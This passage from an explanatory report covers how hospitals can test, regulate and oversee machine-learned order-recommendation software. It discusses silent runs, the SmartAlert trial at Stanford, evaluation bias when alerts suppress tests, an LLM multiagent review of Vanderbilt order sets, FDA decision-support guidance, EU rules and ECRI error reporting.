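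On a real ward, the same doctor sees suggestions for most patients and none for a few, and what she learns from the suggestions affects how she treats the patients without them. If her habits move all the way to the new rate, then in the second round of the table she orders for 74% of patients with the suggestion and 68% of those without it. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of six points, although the rate has risen by 14 points since the software arrived. A hospital would have to withhold the suggestions from entire wards, ideally ones that don't share staff, to measure the whole change.

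Withholding suggestions is easy to justify when nobody knows whether they help, but it would be wrong to withhold warnings with proven value, such as an alarm for a tenfold overdose.

Random withholding can also provide evidence about benefit, as natural experiments based on doctors' differing habits sometimes do. Suppose the order lowers the risk of death by five percentage points for the eight in every 100 patients who get it only because of the suggestion. The average risk among patients with the suggestion then falls by 0.4 points. If 10% of patients die without the suggestion, detecting a difference that small with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 88,000 patients in each group. A large group of hospitals that shared one recommender could reach that number for a common illness such as pneumonia, but a single hospital could not.

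## What testing and rules should come before use?

A hospital should test an order recommender in stages, from stored records to a randomized trial, because each stage can expose failures that the earlier ones miss. US device law requires none of these tests if the software meets four conditions. The hardest to meet is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each suggestion. Researchers have tested OrderRex, ClinicNet and TWICE only on stored records or simulated cases. Stanford's SmartAlert, a machine-learned ordering tool, has been through a randomized trial on real patients, but it predicts blood results instead of doctors' orders.

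### From stored records to live patients

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records from the same hospital | Poor ranking or calibration, including for clinicians left out of training | Different habits and codes elsewhere |
| Records from another hospital or a later year | Lost accuracy, orders with no matching code | Data that arrive late or not at all in live use |
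| Silent running | Broken data feeds, too many alerts, wrong probabilities for current patients | Clinicians who accept bad suggestions or stop reading them |
| Randomized trial | Effects on orders and on patients | Rare harms and later changes in practice |
| Monitoring after launch | Falling accuracy, rare harms | Harms that look like ordinary care |

In silent running, the software stores its predictions for current patients without showing them to anyone. Stored records are already complete, but live software may get a laboratory result an hour late or receive a drug name it can't match to a token. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a framework for running models inside Stanford's live record system. Its developers silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that accuracy on live patients differed from estimates based on stored records.

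A silent run also lets the hospital check whether the suggestions are good. Pharmacists and infection specialists could review what the software would have shown for 300 pneumonia patients at low risk of resistant infection. If it would have suggested vancomycin for 30% of them, the hospital would know that rate to within about five percentage points. Scoring the suggestions against the order log wouldn't reveal at any stage that the vancomycin was probably unnecessary.

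Clinicians don't see the suggestions during a silent run, so it can't show how they would respond to them. Simulated cases with planted errors are a safe way to find out. Only a trial can show whether patients do better when clinicians have the suggestions.

### SmartAlert at Stanford

Many hospital patients have the same blood test every morning even when the result hardly changes. SmartAlert uses a model to predict whether the next result will be stable and, if so, shows the clinician an alert encouraging them to stop the repeat test. *SmartAlert*, a conference abstract, reports that the predictions reached the desired precision with good recall when the system ran live at Stanford Hospital.

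The developers then ran a randomized test of the alert for complete blood counts. Clinicians saw the alert for some patients, while for others the software only recorded that it would have fired. Within 28 hours, 47% of patients whose clinicians saw the alert had another blood count, compared with 66% of the others. That is about one fewer patient retested for every five alerts shown.

A randomized pilot of 9,270 admissions counted tests over 52 hours and found a smaller effect, with 15% fewer blood counts (an average of 1.54 compared with 1.82). It found no worsening in the safety outcomes it tracked. Clinicians may have postponed some of the tests they skipped on the first day.

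When clinicians dismissed the alert, they most often gave medical necessity as the reason. Some had a patient with an upcoming procedure, and others had prescribed a drug that affects blood counts. A model that uses only past laboratory results can't account for a biopsy planned for tomorrow.

SmartAlert is trained to predict the next test result, which is a better label than an order recommender's because it doesn't depend on whether the doctor was right to order the test. But a stable result can still be useful. After an operation, for example, an unchanged blood count is evidence that the patient isn't bleeding.

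It isn't clear that machine learning is needed to reduce repeat blood counts. *Initiative to reduce unnecessary routine daily testing of complete blood counts* describes an ordinary alert for these tests at 11 hospitals. Repeat tests fell by 12.3%, from 73 to 64 per 1,000 patient days, and clinicians removed the order in 20% of the 119,944 cases where the alert appeared.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Stanford's because the 12.3% covers all repeat blood counts, while Stanford's cover only patients for whom the model would have raised an alert. If those patients accounted for 40% of repeat tests, a 29% cut among them would reduce the total by about 12%. A trial that randomized patients between the two kinds of alert would show which works better.

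### Making trials cheaper and measuring the right thing

The record system can automatically enroll and randomize patients for a trial. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes software at UCLA Health that enrolled a patient whenever a clinician started to order a repeat A1c test within 30 days of the last one. The clinician saw an alert for a random half of patients and no alert for the rest. In *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert*, Barnado, Moore and colleagues (2025) describe a silent alert at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that randomizes patients into a study of whether a risk model shortens the time to diagnosis of autoimmune disease.

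A trial of an order recommender needs an outcome that doesn't come from doctors' habits. Detecting a small effect on deaths can take tens of thousands of patients, but a hospital could instead measure how often low-risk pneumonia patients get broad-spectrum antibiotics they don't need. If the rate fell from 30% to 20%, a trial with about 290 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Reviewers who don't know which group each patient was in would have to judge whether the antibiotics were needed.

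Decision-support tools can also affect survival. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, found mixed results for such tools, which differed clearly between those built into clinicians' work and those that only sent passive alerts. In one study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. The tool's developers based its antibiotic advice on guidelines, so we can't tell from this result whether a tool that learned from an order log would do the same.

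### Monitoring a tool that changes what gets recorded

A tool that discourages tests also removes the evidence needed to check it. If a doctor cancels a blood test because the model predicts a stable result, nobody learns whether the model was right. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studies this problem by simulating the use of three Stanford models that flag orders for hematocrit, troponin and sodium tests whose results are predictable.

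Suppose 700 of 1,000 test orders would give a stable result. A model flags 500 orders as likely to be stable, including 450 of those 700, so it catches 64% of the stable results. Doctors then cancel 400 of the 500 flagged orders at random. Among the tests that go ahead, 90 flagged and 250 unflagged ones are stable, so the model seems to catch only 90 of 340, or 26%, although it has not changed. In the Stanford simulation, the apparent AUROC was up to 20% below the true one, which could lead a hospital to switch off a tool that works.

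If a fifth of the flagged tests went ahead, the hospital can count each of them five times. That gives 450 ÷ (450 + 250), the correct 64%. The correction fails if doctors cancel selectively, for example by keeping the tests for patients who worry them. The researchers therefore propose adding randomization to the deployment, so that the hospital has a group in which the alert did not affect who was tested.

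### Checks around the model

A hospital can check the model's recommendations against rules that don't depend on past orders. Suppose the man with pneumonia once had a severe reaction to ceftriaxone. A model may still rank the drug highly, because nearly all pneumonia patients can take it. An allergy rule should remove the drug before the doctor sees the list, and run again when she signs the order, in case someone has updated the record. Drug interactions and duplicate orders need the same two checks.

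Doses need separate rules, because many models don't predict them. If the catalog fills in a standard dose when the doctor clicks a suggestion, the software has to check that dose against the patient's weight and kidney function.

The hospital should also decide which orders the software may suggest. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that hospital technology leaders still rule out some uses of AI, including the chief information and digital officer of Mass General Brigham, the health system whose records trained TWICE. A reasonable list of excluded orders would start with chemotherapy, strong opioids, blood thinners and concentrated potassium. Doctors could still search for these orders, so excluding them would only add some typing.

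*DECIDE-Lab*, a proposal for software that chooses laboratory tests, recommends starting with a single use, such as repeat troponin tests for a suspected heart attack. That makes the results easier to measure, and the screen can show a short reason for each recommendation. A full order recommender covers hundreds of decisions, so a hospital could begin with one illness.

The clinician's signature is the last check, but doctors on London's simulated ward would have let 17% of unsafe doses through. Checks work well together when they fail for different reasons. If a dose rule misses 5% of dangerous doses and the doctor misses 17%, about 0.9% get past both, provided the two failures are unrelated. An unnecessary vancomycin order breaks no allergy or dose rule and looks normal to the doctor, so it could pass every check. To stop it, the hospital needs a rule specific to vancomycin, such as requiring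 a risk factor for resistant infection before the software may suggest the drug.

### Keeping committee lists up to date

Committee-written order sets are a safeguard too, but they are hard to maintain. Vanderbilt has 1,496, and new drugs and guidelines can make any of them outdated. *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could help Vanderbilt's reviewers.

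Their system used five software agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reviewed the order set for errors and gaps, one searched for recent articles, one retrieved relevant passages from reference works, one checked drug names and availability, and one wrote the suggestions. To develop the system, the researchers took 45 order sets, removed a correct drug from each and added an unrelated one. The system identified 41 of the missing drugs and 38 of the unrelated ones. The researchers had used the same 45 sets to adjust its instructions, so its scores would probably be lower on new order sets.

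The researchers then ran it on 71 unaltered order sets, and it made 735 suggestions. Three physicians rated the 96 suggestions for the nine most used sets:

| Rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for | Share of 96 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% |
| Usefulness | 19% |
| Feasibility | 16% |
| Direct impact | 12% |

The physicians judged 11% of the suggestions redundant and none of them invented. A single physician reviewed the other 639 suggestions and also found 19% useful, including at least one for 52 of the 62 sets. One suggestion, to add the blood thinner apixaban to the orders after knee replacement, led the team to request a change to the live order set.

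The main burden is reviewers' time. Running the system on all of Vanderbilt's sets would cost less than $900, but at the same rate it would produce about 15,000 suggestions, about 12,000 of which wouldn't be useful. A filter that learned from the physicians' ratings removed 29% of the suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones, but only about one in four of the remaining suggestions was useful.

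The order log played a smaller part here than it does in a recommender. Liu and colleagues used it to check whether suggestions matched actual ordering, and 46% did. The apixaban suggestion was one of them, because doctors were often ordering the drug separately. Logs are useful for finding gaps like this, and the committee can then decide whether to close them.

### The US test for software that isn't a device

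The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that recommends treatment can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is final, according to FDA, but not legally binding. Software has to meet all four conditions:

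| Condition, in brief | How an order recommender might fare |
|---|---|
| It doesn't process medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Depends on the inputs |
| It displays or analyzes medical information | Diagnoses and single test results qualify |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | A ranked list of options qualifies |
| The professional can independently review the basis, so as not to rely primarily on the software | Open to argument |

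The condition about signals could exclude more models than one might expect, because FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. Its examples include hourly heart rates from a patient's record and a series of troponin results over 24 hours. TWICE uses bedside measurements taken around the clock, so it would probably be a device regardless of what its developers explained to doctors. A model that used only past orders, diagnoses and occasional test results would have a better chance of meeting the condition.

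One of FDA's examples of exempt software closely matches the case of the man with pneumonia. It gives clinicians a list of test and treatment orders for adults with pneumonia symptoms, based on clinical guidelines. The examples also include alerts about drug interactions, allergies and redundant test orders, so most of the rules around a model could be exempt even if the model isn't. All of these still have to meet the review condition.

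Software that gives one specific instruction doesn't meet the condition on recommendations. But FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA doesn't explain in the guidance how it will decide that only one option is appropriate.

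Urgency also matters because FDA considers a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. National Law Review notes that the agency will consider the level of automation along with the time pressure. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". A suggestion to treat dangerously low blood pressure is surely urgent, but whether the first antibiotic for pneumonia is urgent could depend on how ill the patient is.

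### Can a model trained on order logs pass the review condition?

FDA doesn't rule out machine learning, but it recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how well it performed in validation. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and show which data are missing. The developers of an order recommender could do all of this. For example, they could name the hospital and years the training data came from, publish accuracy for different groups of patients, and list the entries in the record that most affected each suggestion.

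One of FDA's examples of a device is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the review condition because the clinician can't tell which inputs it used, how the developers separated and balanced their datasets, or which variables influenced the recommendation. Developers could fix each of these problems by disclosing more.

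The opposing argument is that a doctor who sees that 80% of similar patients got vancomycin still can't judge whether those patients needed it. FDA's examples that meet the review condition rest mostly on guidelines or clinical studies, which contain evidence about what helps. None of its examples involves a model trained on order logs.

Listing influential entries doesn't fully solve this, because the list shows what moved the model, not why the order would be right.

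The argument against seems stronger for a plain list of likely orders. A developer could improve the odds by giving every suggestion a reason that a doctor can check, such as "guideline treatment for pneumonia; no resistant bacteria on record". The software would leave out any order without such a reason, and the model would only sort the rest. But many ordinary orders have no guideline behind them, so the list would be much shorter than the model's own.

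Software that fails the condition can still reach hospitals, but it counts as a device and may need FDA review before sale. Meeting the condition shows only that a doctor could review the advice, so a hospital still needs evidence that doctors do review it and that patients benefit.

### Rules for record vendors and in Europe

A separate US rule covers companies that sell certified health record software. Since January 2025, vendors that supply predictive decision support have had to let customers see information about it, including its purpose, training data, known risks and validation. The rule does not require vendors to show that a model works, and it gives a hospital no outside information about a model the hospital built itself. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed dropping the disclosure requirements, so a hospital would be wise to write them into its contracts.

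The European Union has no close equivalent of the US exemption. Software that gives doctors information for treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device there, even if doctors can review its reasoning, and usually needs an assessment by an independent body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such devices as high-risk and requires, among other things, risk management, record-keeping, good-quality training data and human oversight by people who are able to stay aware of automation bias.

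Under the act's original timetable, these requirements would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2028. The medical device rules apply in the meantime. European hospitals that plan to buy a recommender should ask the vendor which date it is planning for.

### Reporting errors and switching the software off

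Hospitals need a way to learn about errors that testing missed. In 2026, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. It says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

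ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These figures don't give an error rate, because ECRI didn't count how often the respondents' hospitals used the tools.

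Bad suggestions from an order recommender would be especially hard to catch through reports. If a doctor accepts vancomycin from a list and the patient recovers, nobody has a reason to report it, even if the drug was unnecessary. Staff will mostly report visible mistakes, such as a suggested drug the patient is allergic to. To find the others, the hospital would have to regularly review a random sample of accepted suggestions.

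Staff must also feel able to report problems with AI. ECRI, which ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient safety concerns for 2026, advises hospitals to encourage these reports and investigate them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List*.

In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but that Schabacker gave no timetable. The project covers devices, so recommenders that are not regulated as devices may fall outside it.

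Schabacker also doubted that a nominal human review gives much protection. A hospital can require a clinician to look at an X-ray without knowing how often the clinician catches the AI's errors. For an order recommender, a hospital could measure this by asking pharmacists to recheck a sample of signed suggestions.

Before launch, a hospital should name who can override a suggestion, who can suspend the software across a ward and who can decide that it is safe to restart. A doctor can override a suggestion by ignoring it, but a pharmacist who notices a run of bad suggestions at night needs someone with the authority to switch the software off. The team could also agree on triggers for suspension beforehand. For example, it could suspend all antibiotic suggestions if reviewers reject more than one in ten. Retraining should count as a restart, with a new silent run before the new version appears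 on screen.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, published a brief assigning distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and healthcare organizations. A doctor can reasonably be held responsible for harm if she signs an order that was plainly wrong for her patient, but she can't know that the vendor trained the model on four-year-old records or that the hospital skipped the silent run.
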